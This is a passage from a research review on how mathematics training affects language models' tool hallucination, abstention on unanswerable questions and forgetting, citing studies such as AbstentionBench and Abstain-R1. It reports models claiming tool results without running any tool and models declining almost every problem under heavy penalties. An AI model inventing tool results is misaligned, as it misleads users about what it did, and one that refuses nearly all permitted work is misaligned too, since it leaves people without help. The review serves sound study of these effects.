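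Across 13 models, Gurram found that the share of cases in which a model reported a tool's result without running any tool ranged from 0% to 42.5%. Gurram attributes much of this to the software around the model, which allowed it to write a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, so the episode ended before the tool could run. Rates of invented tool use can therefore depend heavily on how a test handles replies, which is a reason to repeat the SimpleToolHalluBench measurements with a different set-up.

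## Answering questions that cannot be answered

The model should decline every request in the tool-hallucination test, but training on GSM8K gives it no practice at declining. If training rewards only correct final answers, a model may learn to always give an answer, even when a request calls for a tool it doesn't have. This possible explanation involves neither overfitting in the textbook sense nor reasoning as such. If it is right, the same training should also make models answer unanswerable questions that don't involve tools.

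### Reasoning models on unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) brings together 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, depend on recent events or leave out a necessary detail. For three of the datasets, the researchers took mathematics and science questions from existing tests, including GSM8K, and deleted everything before the final question. One of these asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 metres above the ground, without giving the ladder's length or any other speed.

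The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Saying "I don't know", asking for the missing detail and pointing out the false premise all count as abstaining. Another language model labels the responses, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. Abstention recall was 66% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and 46% for the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It was 71% for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct and 43% for s1.1, a version fine-tuned on long worked solutions. The abstract's average fall of 24% is therefore in percentage points, and in relative terms recall fell by about a third. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 3 and 5 points. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where reasoning training is supposed to help most.

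Longer reasoning didn't help either. Kirichenko and colleagues capped s1.1's reasoning at between 512 and 4,096 tokens. With larger budgets its accuracy rose, but its abstention got worse on unanswerable word problems and didn't improve on the shortened GSM8K questions. OpenAI's o1 showed no such trend. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, its recall was 63%, 78% and 60% on the science questions, and about 95% throughout on GSM8K. Its overall recall of 66% was close to that of ordinary chat models, so reasoning models aren't necessarily bad at abstaining.

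Each reasoning model started from the chat model it is paired with, so differences in architecture or pretraining can't explain the gap. These pairs therefore give a better-controlled comparison than the distilled 7B pair in the tool experiments. But comparing finished models can't show whether the damage came from the choice of problems, the long solutions, or simply further training that weakened the effects of earlier chat training. Without checkpoints, it also can't distinguish over-specialisation from overtraining.

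The test procedure may have contributed too. After s1.1 finished reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues added the words "Final Answer:", which prompt the model to answer. On the ladder question, s1.1 wrote several times that the length was missing, tried various lengths, and then chose one of the multiple-choice options anyway. When the judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more abstentions, though also more false ones. So the model could often still detect that something was missing, which is evidence that forgetting isn't the full explanation.

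### Mathematics training and refusals

To see what training does, one has to test the same model before and after. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, did this with four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which they trained with RL on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They also told the models in every question to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. They used PPO, an older RL algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, so the result doesn't depend on the details of GRPO.

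Refusal rates fell for all four models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the GSM8K tool experiment, the rate on 600 unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%, a drop of about ten standard errors. The other three models ended at 1% or less. Refusals also fell on SelfAware, a set of factual questions without known answers, such as where all aliens live. These drops are an off-target effect of mathematics training, unrelated to tools.

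Part of the fall in refusals could be a change in wording. An answer counted as a refusal only if the model put the exact phrase "I don't know" in its answer box, so a model that instead explained why the problem was unsolvable would have counted as failing to refuse.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned the reward. The table compares the models after training with and without these problems.

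| Model | Refusal, word problems (%) | Refusal, factual questions (%) | Accuracy, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 |

The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. At 30%, its average refusal rate reached about 90%. At 50%, however, the average mathematics accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45%.

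The apparently good transfer to factual questions is hard to interpret because the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every one would have scored 100%. All of the answerable tests were in mathematics, so the experiment shows that refusing carried over to another subject, but not that the models had learned when to refuse there.

### Ravikumar's argument

Ravikumar uses the invented tools and the AbstentionBench results to argue that public benchmarks should give credit for declining. The part of the argument that concerns mathematics training has four steps:

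1. The GSM8K reward is 0 for any response that lacks the correct number, so declining earns no more than a wrong answer.
2. GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, so a refusal becomes less likely whenever another response in the group is correct.
3. No training problem rewards declining, so the model learns a policy of always producing an answer.
4. The model applies this policy to requests where it should decline, including requests for missing tools.

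Suppose a model writes eight responses to a problem, of which two are correct, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.25, so the refusal and each wrong answer get an advantage of −0.25, while each correct answer gets +0.75. The seven attempts together get +0.25, so the update shifts probability from declining to attempting, even though most of the attempts failed.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a general formula. Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ responses in a group take an option with a certain reward $b$, here declining, and the rest attempt an answer that earns $r$ with probability $p$. The expected advantage of declining is

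$$A_{\text{decline}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr)$$

With the usual reward for mathematics, $b$ is 0 and $r$ is 1, so declining has a negative expected advantage in any group that contains an attempt that has some chance of succeeding. The first two steps of the argument are therefore sound.

The third step is weaker than it looks, because RL can directly discourage only the refusals that the model writes. Before training, the model that Bottman and Oblomkov used declined 2% of GSM8K problems, even though the prompt offered that option. At that rate, about 15% of groups of eight responses would contain a refusal. If the prompts in the GSM8K tool experiment didn't offer the option, refusals were probably even rarer, and the habit of answering must have come mostly from reinforcing answers. Shi and colleagues offered the option in every prompt, so training had more refusals to discourage.

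The dispute is over the fourth step. Ravikumar supports it with the rise in invented tools after GSM8K training, but that rise is the result the step is meant to explain. The fall in refusals on factual questions is better evidence because it comes from a separate experiment and shows an effect carrying over from mathematics to another subject.

If the model has learned a habit rather than lost an ability, it should still be able to tell answerable requests from unanswerable ones. Nobody seems to have checked this for the GSM8K tool model, but Bottman and Oblomkov checked something similar with logic puzzles. Their model had to say whether a statement followed from given facts and rules, and they deliberately rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof. In some runs, the model came to answer "derivable" almost every time. A simple classifier that they had fitted to the model's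 activations before RL could still separate the two kinds of puzzle. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. So a reward can change a model's answers without removing the distinction from its activations.

Ravikumar also says that a single intervention would refute the wider argument if it had no mechanism for abstaining and still fixed invented tools, the loss of abstention in AbstentionBench, and the tendency of small models to delete text that a safety check has flagged rather than rewrite it. This is too demanding to be much of a test, because the fourth step could be false even if nobody ever finds such an intervention.

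### Training without a reward, and the thinking step

The argument as stated is about rewards, so it doesn't cover SFT, which has none. Yet both reasoning models in the AbstentionBench pairs came from SFT on worked solutions, as did the distilled models that invented more tools. The argument could be broadened to say that SFT on examples that never show a model declining to answer also makes declining less likely. This is plausible, but the important factor would then be the lack of such examples, and rewarding correct answers would be just one way of training without them.

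Tülu 3, a series of open models with a released checkpoint after each stage of training, allows a rough comparison of the two. Average abstention recall in the 8B model was 43% after SFT, 53% after preference training and 51% after RL with checkable rewards. In the 70B model it was 57%, 67% and 66%. The RL stage, which Ravikumar's argument is about, lowered recall by only 1 or 2 points, though it also included instruction-following tasks, so it isn't a pure test. For questions with missing context, the sharp drop came during SFT, and Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the SFT data contained too few such questions.

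Adding examples of declining doesn't always solve the problem. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) reports that models answered too many unanswerable questions about time even after SFT meant to teach abstention. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes a more lasting effect. A model trained with SFT on 23,056 unanswerable and 56,780 answerable mathematics problems, followed by mathematics RL, abstained much more often than one trained with the paper's own method.

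The argument also does not easily explain the effect of written reasoning. Yin and colleagues trained a model on tool tasks with and without it, using the same reward, which did not reward declining in either run. If the simplest version of the argument were right, invented tools should have increased by similar amounts in both runs, but the rise in the no-tool rate was about eight times as large with reasoning.

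A more careful version of the argument does predict some difference, because in the formula the pressure against declining grows with the success rate $p$, and the thinking run was more successful. If the average reward approximates $p$, the final values of 0.45 and 0.28 imply that the pressure was about 1.6 times as strong in the thinking run. A difference of that size seems unlikely to account for such a large gap, but small differences can add up over many steps, so this doesn't rule out the argument.

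Thinking can also affect abstention without further training. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models on questions about what a robot had seen. Prompting them to reason before answering made models with 8 to 32 billion parameters worse at abstaining and a 2-billion-parameter model only marginally better. Ravikumar's argument can't explain these changes, because prompting doesn't update the weights.

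The two explanations may work together. Training on solvable problems could give a model the habit of answering, and reasoning could make that habit easier to act on by letting the model fill in whatever is missing, as s1.1 did with the length of the ladder.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

If models answer unanswerable questions because declining earns no reward, rewarding them for declining should reduce the problem. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with SFT and then GRPO, using about 30% unanswerable questions in the RL stage. On these questions, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and a correct explanation of what was missing earned another 0.7. The model's refusal rate on unanswerable test questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%. When they left unanswerable questions out of training, the rate was only 4.4%.

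On solvable problems, "I don't know" earned −1 and a wrong answer earned 0, so refusing was worse than guessing. Refusals on unanswerable questions increased anyway. Discouraging refusals on solvable problems is therefore not enough to stop a model from declining elsewhere, provided that training also includes problems where declining is right.

Liang and colleagues' method raised accuracy on answerable questions from the original model's 48.8% to 57.2%, consistent with their claim that it preserves performance on these questions. But teaching the model to decline made it perform substantially worse on them than ordinary training did. The version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5% accuracy and wrongly refused only 0.5% of answerable questions, compared with 20.4% for the full version.

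The improvement carried over to other tests. On Abstain-QA, which Liang and colleagues hadn't used in training, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, while wrong refusals rose only from 15.3% to 16.8%. This is better evidence than Shi and colleagues' factual test because it shows that the model became more selective and didn't just refuse more questions of every kind.

How much a wrong answer costs matters as well. In another set of runs, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and deducted a penalty, $\lambda$, for each wrong answer. A correct answer earned 1, and "I don't know" earned nothing. Attempting a problem then pays off on average when

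$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The model initially got about 70% of its attempts right, so the break-even penalty was about 2.3. With a penalty of about 0.6, it declined 1% of new problems in one run and 3% in another. With a penalty of about 9.4, it declined at least 99% in both runs, including every problem it had solved eight times out of eight before training, even though answering those would still have given a higher expected reward. The model had learned a general habit of declining, which supports Ravikumar's idea that such habits spread. It also shows that rewarding abstention can make a model useless in a different way, because it declines almost everything.

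A penalty of about 2.9 worked better. The model declined more often on problems it had found difficult, but it still answered 94% of all problems because its accuracy had improved enough during training to make most attempts worthwhile.

Other 2026 results are mixed. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that RL on questions with missing premises slightly improved results on hard mathematics. But it counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, so the results might not show an increase in unnecessary refusals. In *When Silence Is Golden*, RL made a model more honest on easier questions about time, but on harder ones the model more often answered when it should have abstained.

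None of these experiments measured invented tools, and Liang and colleagues say they don't know how well the learned behaviour transfers to tool use. Including unanswerable problems in mathematics training can prevent much of the loss of refusals on other questions, but it is unknown whether this would also prevent the rise in invented tools, because a model that learns to spot a missing number in a word problem may not notice that it has no clock.

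## Mathematics-only training tested on other tasks

Researchers tested for invented tools and lost refusals because they suspected mathematics training would affect them. Results from broader tests are more favourable, at least for RL. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether rising mathematics scores reflect general problem-solving ability or "just narrow overfitting". In their main experiment, RL on mathematics problems also improved a model on most other tasks, while SFT on the same problems made it much worse at many of them.

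### A survey of reasoning models

Huan and colleagues first tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models on twelve benchmarks in three groups. The mathematics group consists of competition problems. The "other reasoning" group covers programming, graduate-level science, health-care exams and ACPBench, a multiple-choice test of planning. The "non-reasoning" group tests whether models can answer questions about a passage (CoQA), follow instructions (IFEval), tell facts from fabrications (HaluEval) and apply common sense about time (MC-TACO).

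To compare models, they defined a transferability index. For each benchmark $b$ in a group $g$, take the change in score relative to the model before reasoning training, then average over the group:

$$G_g = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{b \in g} \frac{\text{after}_b - \text{before}_b}{\text{before}_b}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of benchmarks in the group.

The index for non-reasoning tasks compares this average with the one for mathematics:

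$$TI_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{G_{\text{non}}}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

In the main experiment, the RL model's four mathematics scores rose by 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 176%. Its non-reasoning scores rose by 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, an average of 52%. The index is therefore about 29, meaning the average relative improvement on non-reasoning tasks was about 29% as large as in mathematics.

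Most of that comes from one benchmark, CoQA, where the score rose 182%, from 10.0 to 28.2. This rise has a large effect on the index because the starting score was so low. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5.

The denominator, which is the gain in mathematics, can also make the index misleading. Of the two SFT models in the same experiment, one lost 65% of its non-reasoning performance on average and has an index of −41, while the other lost 45% and has an index of −250. The second model's index is six times worse because it gained much less in mathematics. So the sign of the index is informative, but its size is hard to interpret.

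The detailed results list 15 models, nine trained with SFT and six with RL. The non-reasoning index was negative for all nine SFT models, ranging from −3 to −166, and positive for five of the six RL models. The index for other reasoning tasks was positive for all six RL models and eight of the nine SFT models.

This looks like strong evidence for RL, but the two sets of models also had different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models began as chat models, while all six RL models began as base models, which have had no chat training. A chat model has more instruction-following ability to lose, and a base model has more to gain. The best-matched pair in the survey shared a base model and a dataset, and its indices were −57 for SFT and +39 for RL. (That dataset also included subjects like chemistry and business, so it isn't a test of mathematics alone.)

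### The same problems with SFT and with RL

For the main experiment, Huan and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained two with SFT on solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct final answers. One of the two learned from solutions with long reasoning and the other from solutions without it. They trained the third with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers and no penalty for drifting from the original model.

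The table gives the average score in each group.

| Task group | Before training | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(These averages come from the individual scores. The paper prints 60.0 for the RL model on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

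Some of these changes probably reflect how the models present their answers. The base model scored 10.7 on ACPBench, lower than expected from guessing on a multiple-choice test. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same base model at 54.3. The SFT model's apparent gain in other reasoning comes almost entirely from ACPBench, the planning test. Without it, the other-reasoning average rises from 36.6 to only 37.5 with long-reasoning SFT, compared with 46.2 with RL.

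The same problem affects the drops in score. After long-reasoning SFT, the HaluEval score fell from 35.7 to 2.3, far below the roughly 50 that guessing would earn on its yes-or-no questions. As with the natural language inference result described earlier, this suggests that the model stopped answering in the expected form rather than lost the ability to tell facts from fabrications.

### Is this overfitting?

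Memorisation doesn't explain the SFT losses, because the long-reasoning model improved on mathematics problems outside its training set. Its average across the four mathematics benchmarks rose by 22 points, although its OlympiadBench score fell slightly. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a US competition, its score rose from 9.3 to 37.0, which wouldn't have happened if it had merely memorised its training problems.

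Over-specialisation fits much better, since the model improved at new mathematics problems and got worse at other tasks. Overtraining is unlikely after only 1.5 epochs, and the losses may even come from stopping too early. Ren and colleagues ran the one-epoch experiment described earlier to replicate this result, and most of the losses reversed with longer training. Their model's HaluEval score was 54.7 before training and 72.8 at the end. When they compared SFT with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates, SFT did better on all five tests of mathematics and other reasoning, and results on general abilities were mixed. So the gap between SFT and RL that Huan and colleagues found depends partly on when training stops.

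It's also unclear how much of the damage is specific to mathematics. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) trained separate adapters for Llama 3.2 3B on nine datasets and tested each on the other tasks. The mathematics adapter raised GSM8K accuracy from 9.8% to 45.0% but lowered accuracy at classifying the sentiment of product reviews from 63.6% to 46.1%. An adapter trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another lowered sentiment accuracy much further, to 5.9%, while one trained on programming raised it to 70.9%. Krishna and colleagues attribute many of these effects more to features like the typical length of the training answers and the balance of labels than to the subject.

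The gains may not require the losses either. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that SFT on worked reasoning suppresses some internal features (patterns of activity) that only the base model uses. Blocking changes to those features during training preserved the reasoning improvement, while blocking changes to the features that the base and fine-tuned models share eliminated it.

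### Measuring how far a model has moved

Huan and colleagues also looked for differences in how far SFT and RL had moved the model from its starting point. One measure was KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the next token:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the two models' probabilities for token $t$. The divergence is zero if the models agree completely. If the original model assigns two words a probability of 50% each and the tuned model assigns them 70% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.08. If the tuned model assigns them 90% and 10%, it is about 0.37.

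On mathematics problems, the divergence from the base model was 0.084 for the RL model and 0.372 for the SFT model trained without long reasoning. On IFEval's instructions, which have nothing to do with mathematics, it was 0.019 and 0.283. So RL changed the model mostly on mathematics, while SFT changed it about three-quarters as much on the unrelated instructions as on mathematics.

Another measure, token rank shift, is how far each token in the tuned model's answer has moved from its rank in the original model. If the original model ranked a token fifth and the tuned model ranks it first, the token has moved four places. The average shift was 0.98 places for the RL model and 10.6 for the same SFT model.

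In one example, the models had to write a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. The RL model's reply contained 14 shifted tokens, including the brackets. The SFT model's contained 158, many of them words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are typical of long mathematical reasoning. Part of this difference comes from length, because a model that reasons longer writes more tokens that could shift. But the SFT model still showed a habit from mathematics in a task that doesn't need it.

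A third measure is less convincing. Huan and colleagues compressed each layer's activations to two dimensions and measured how far their average position had moved. On non-reasoning tasks, the shift was almost the same for the RL model (36.9) and the long-reasoning SFT model (38.2), although the RL model had improved by 8 points and the SFT model had lost 25. The other SFT model shifted by 113.7 but lost less. The size of the shift evidently doesn't predict how much performance a model will lose.

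### Drift and the model's own answers

*RL's Razor* proposes that forgetting depends on drift. If so, the KL divergence on the new task is enough to predict forgetting, without testing any old tasks. One test of this involved training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with dozens of settings. RL barely changed the average score on six unrelated benchmarks, but SFT lowered it sharply even when mathematics improved only slightly. Across the language-model experiments, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% in the toy digit task.

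The toy task also tests the cause more directly. The model had to answer an even handwritten digit with any even digit and an odd one with any odd digit, so many different sets of answers were correct. The researchers ran SFT on the correct set closest to what the original model already tended to answer. The resulting model forgot even less than the RL model. SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model also did as well as RL. So SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL if its examples stay close to what the model already does.

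RL keeps the model close to the original because it is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just written. RL can therefore only reinforce answers that the model already produces with some probability, whereas SFT on another model's text can train it on answers it would almost never produce.

Unlike SFT, RL also makes wrong answers less likely and often penalises drift, and either of these might protect old abilities. *RL's Razor* found that on-policy methods retained more with or without negative examples. *Retaining by Doing* found that removing the drift penalty usually made little difference. It also tested SFT on correct answers that the model had written itself. When the model wrote them all before training, it still forgot much more than with RL. Forgetting fell substantially when it wrote new ones at the start of each epoch, so the answers need to come from a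 recent version of the model.

It is surprising that RL forgets less than SFT, because RL tends to concentrate probability on a few kinds of answer, while SFT spreads it over every kind in the data. That concentration might be expected to make RL lose old abilities sooner. *Retaining by Doing* examined this with a simulation in which old knowledge and the new task are two separate peaks of probability. If the model has only one peak to move, RL does forget slightly more, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old knowledge compared with 0.64 for SFT. If it has two, RL can move one towards the new task and leave the other almost unchanged, while SFT loses 0.12 of the overlap. A language model that can already do many things is probably more like the second case.

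A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, presented in 2026, takes the same view, identifying on-policy training as the key to transfer, whether the signal comes from a reward or from supervised examples. This is a better explanation than "RL generalises and SFT doesn't", but the modest correlation in *Retaining by Doing* described earlier suggests that drift leaves much unexplained. Average forgetting also doesn't show which abilities a model loses.

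### What an average can hide

These results and the rise in invented tools after RL on GSM8K can both hold, because a model's average score can improve while one behaviour gets much worse. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, RL added a total of 30.3 points across the four non-reasoning tests. If they had included a fifth test and its score had fallen by 30 points, the group average would still have gone up. None of their twelve benchmarks measures whether a model declines a request when it lacks the right tool.

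Cheng and colleagues ran a nearly identical experiment, using the same base model and mathematics data with 200 steps of GRPO. The average score on the same four non-reasoning tests rose from about 41 to 51, but all of the rise came from CoQA and MC-TACO. IFEval fell from 66.2 to 59.6 and HaluEval from 35.8 to 29.1, whereas both had risen in Huan and colleagues' run. Accuracy on a test of refusing harmful requests also fell, from 74.0 to 66.3.

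The off-target effects also depend on the model. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a chat model, many off-target scores moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's. For example, the ACPBench planning score rose from 54.3 to 66.1 for Qwen but fell from 69.3 to 65.0 for Gemma.

They explain this with a simplified theory in which a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. For a new request $x$, let $S$ be the strategies that training most favoured on related problems, and $M$ the strategies that would work. With idealised training, the chance of picking a working strategy becomes

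$$\pi_{RL}(M \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M \mid x)}{\pi_0(S \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities before training. In other words, RL discards the strategies outside $S$ and keeps the original proportions among the rest. Suppose a model picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and training favours A and B. Afterwards it picks A 62.5% of the time, B 37.5% and C never. A task that needs B gets easier, while one that needs C becomes impossible, even though the model has stayed as close as it can to its original preferences. If C is "say that the tool is missing", this would produce invented tools without any broad forgetting.

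The theory assumes, among other things, that training problems don't overlap in their features, and real models don't discard strategies so completely. Cheng and colleagues still found some narrowing in Qwen. Over 16 attempts at each of 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. But about 13% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that the base model hadn't used in its 16 attempts at the same question, so training also brought out rare strategies.

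The benefits of RL also vary by subject. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that performance on mathematics, programming and science improved a lot after RL on other subjects, while performance on logic, simulation and questions about tables improved little. The last three are less common in pretraining data, so the model may have learned fewer useful strategies for RL to bring out.

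### Function calling after mathematics training

Cheng and colleagues also tested tool use. After mathematics RL, Qwen's score fell from 30.9 to 22.7 and Gemma's rose from 43.3 to 52.6. The test seems to be very small, since all seven tool-use scores in the paper correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 97. If that is the size of the test, each change is only about 1.3 standard errors, and chance could easily explain both the apparent harm to Qwen and the apparent positive transfer in Gemma.

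The SFT results are much clearer. Training on mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B lowered the tool-use score to 4.1 for Qwen and 9.3 for Gemma, each more than five standard errors below the starting score. Some of the drop may come from long answers, because the test cut replies off at 4,096 tokens and the SFT models reasoned before answering.

A more extreme case shows that a model can keep an ability that it has almost stopped using. Goedel-Prover-V2 is a version of Qwen3-32B trained, mostly by SFT, on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics to write computer-checkable proofs in the language Lean. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its accuracy on part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard was 4.6%, compared with 89.4% for the original model.

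They then trained it on 100 examples of using a search tool to find theorems for Lean proofs. Accuracy on the function-calling test rose to 83.8%, although the examples contained no general-purpose functions and used a different format for calls. Even with 128 passes through them, 100 examples from one narrow setting seem too few to teach general function calling from scratch, so the earlier training more likely suppressed the ability than erased it. The retrained model also solved 48 of the 186 problems in one set of proofs, up from 40, when allowed 32 attempts at each, because it could now look up theorems.

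The Goedel-Prover result suggests that fine-tuning over-specialised the model without permanently removing its ability to call tools. Goedel-Prover stopped making tool calls that it should have made, whereas the model in the GSM8K experiment claimed to use tools it didn't have. A test that only checks whether a model can call the right function would miss these false claims.

In *ROSS* (2026), the AllSpark Team first trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on mathematics with RL, then used SFT on correct answers the model had written earlier in that training, applying the loss only to passages that another model judged useful. After the SFT, the score for multi-turn function calling rose from 44.12 to 45.62, and the programming and instruction-following scores rose too. The function-calling scores correspond to 353 and 365 correct answers out of 800, a difference of only 0.6 standard errors, so the safest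 conclusion is that the extra mathematics training did no clear harm. Because the comparison starts from the model after RL, it can't show whether the RL itself helped or harmed function calling.

The choice of training passages seems to matter. In a related experiment, the model first learned from several teacher models. SFT on all its earlier correct answers then lowered its instruction-following score from 44.6 to 41.5, while SFT on the selected passages raised it to 47.8. So a model can pick up habits from its own writing that make it worse at other tasks.

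## Repeating the same worked solutions

Many people suspect repetition first when they speak of overfitting, but most experiments don't isolate it, because a longer run both repeats the examples more often and makes more updates. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, varied repetition while keeping the number of updates fixed, then checked whether the trained skill survived further training on something else.

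Developers often teach models to reason by training them repeatedly on the same worked solutions. Two well-known recipes, s1 and LIMO, use a thousand solutions or fewer and go through them 5 and 15 times respectively. Repetition can look like a clear improvement when models are tested at the end of training. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Olmo3-7B on 400 long solutions for 128 epochs and another on 51,200 solutions for one epoch, which takes the same number of updates. The copy trained on repeated solutions scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests. Part of the gain probably came from learning to finish answers within the length limit, since single-epoch models finished only 24% of theirs, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. Loss on held-out solutions rose with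 repetition, which would normally suggest overfitting, but accuracy on new problems improved. Kopiczko and colleagues didn't train the models any further, so they couldn't tell whether the gains would last.

### Separating repeated texts from few problems

Sheikh collected correct solutions that Qwen3.5-9B-Base had written itself, and trained LoRA adapters on them in three ways. Each run made 140 updates with 32 solutions per batch, or 4,480 solutions in total.

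| Run | Problems | Times each problem appears | Times each solution appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 579 | about 8 | about 8 |
| Once-trained | 4,480 | 1 | 1 |
| Fresh-solution | 579 | about 8 | about 1 |

Comparing the drilled and once-trained models can't by itself show that repetition does harm, because the drilled model also trains on far fewer problems, which might cause damage even if no text were repeated. The fresh-solution run uses the drilled model's 579 problems, in the same order and equally often, but with a different correct solution each time. If having few problems is harmful, the fresh-solution model should do worse than the once-trained model, like the drilled one, but it should match the once-trained model if the harm comes from repeating the texts.

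The test set has 221 new competition problems from MATH-500, and each model answers every problem four times. Sheikh's main measure is forced accuracy, which is accuracy when each response is started with the marker that opens the reasoning block, so that the model always reasons first. The untrained model already solves 94.7% of the problems this way. Without the marker supplied, it opens the block in only 39% of its answers, while the drilled and once-trained models do so every time. Training therefore made the model reason more often but hardly changed its accuracy when it does.

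### After another round of training

All three models scored about 95% at the end of this training. Sheikh then trained each adapter further on data that doesn't teach mathematics. The mildest stage resembles what a developer might plausibly do next: one epoch on 8,544 everyday instructions and responses written by people, at the same learning rate as before. Two stress tests ran for only 20 updates, but at three times that rate. One used the same kind of instructions, and the other used programming puzzles with example answers that contain no reasoning.

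| Model | Forced accuracy before (%) | After one epoch of instructions (%) | After instruction stress test (%) | After answer-only stress test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| Untrained | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |

To compare two models, Sheikh subtracts one model's loss from the other's. If $h$ is accuracy before the later stage and $e$ accuracy after it, the extra loss of the drilled model ($D$) over the once-trained model ($O$) is

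$$(h_D - e_D) - (h_O - e_O)$$

For the epoch of instructions, this gives (95.4 − 86.0) − (94.6 − 94.8) = 9.6 points, with a 95% interval from 6.9 to 12.4. The fresh-solution model was trained on the same few problems and lost almost nothing at any stage, so the small number of problems can't explain the drilled model's losses.

With a fixed number of updates, repeating texts also means using fewer different ones. A checkpoint from the drilled run after about one pass helps separate these two effects. It had trained on all 579 texts with little repetition, and it lost only about a point in each stress test. It had also made far fewer updates, but the once-trained model made the full number and was equally robust. The damage therefore seems to require going over the same texts repeatedly, and it grew with the number of passes. In the instruction stress test, the drilled model lost about 1 point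 after three passes, 9.5 after five and 36.1 after nearly eight.

Sheikh also tested the models on 59 harder problems from the AIME competition. The drilled and once-trained models again started out level, at 69.9% and 69.5%, so the easier test, where a score of 95% left little room for differences, probably hadn't hidden an existing weakness in the drilled model. After the instruction stress test, the drilled model scored 22.0% and the once-trained model 70.8%. These figures are rough because there were so few problems, but a gap that large is well beyond chance.

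### How well the result repeats

The intervals above account only for uncertainty from the choice of test problems. To see how much the result varies between training runs, Sheikh repeated the 9B experiment with new problems and new random starting points. Sheikh also tried other models and training texts. The table gives the drilled model's extra loss in points.

| Experiment | Instruction stress test | Answer-only stress test |
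|---|---|---|
| First run | 36.2 | 73.1 |
| First run, different repeated solutions | 12.6 | 88.6 |
| Second run | 61.1 | not run |
| Third run | 48.9 | not run |
| Larger adapter | 38.9 | 82.9 |
| Solutions written by gpt-oss-120b | 59.6 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 38.3 | 72.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 59.2 | 40.0 |

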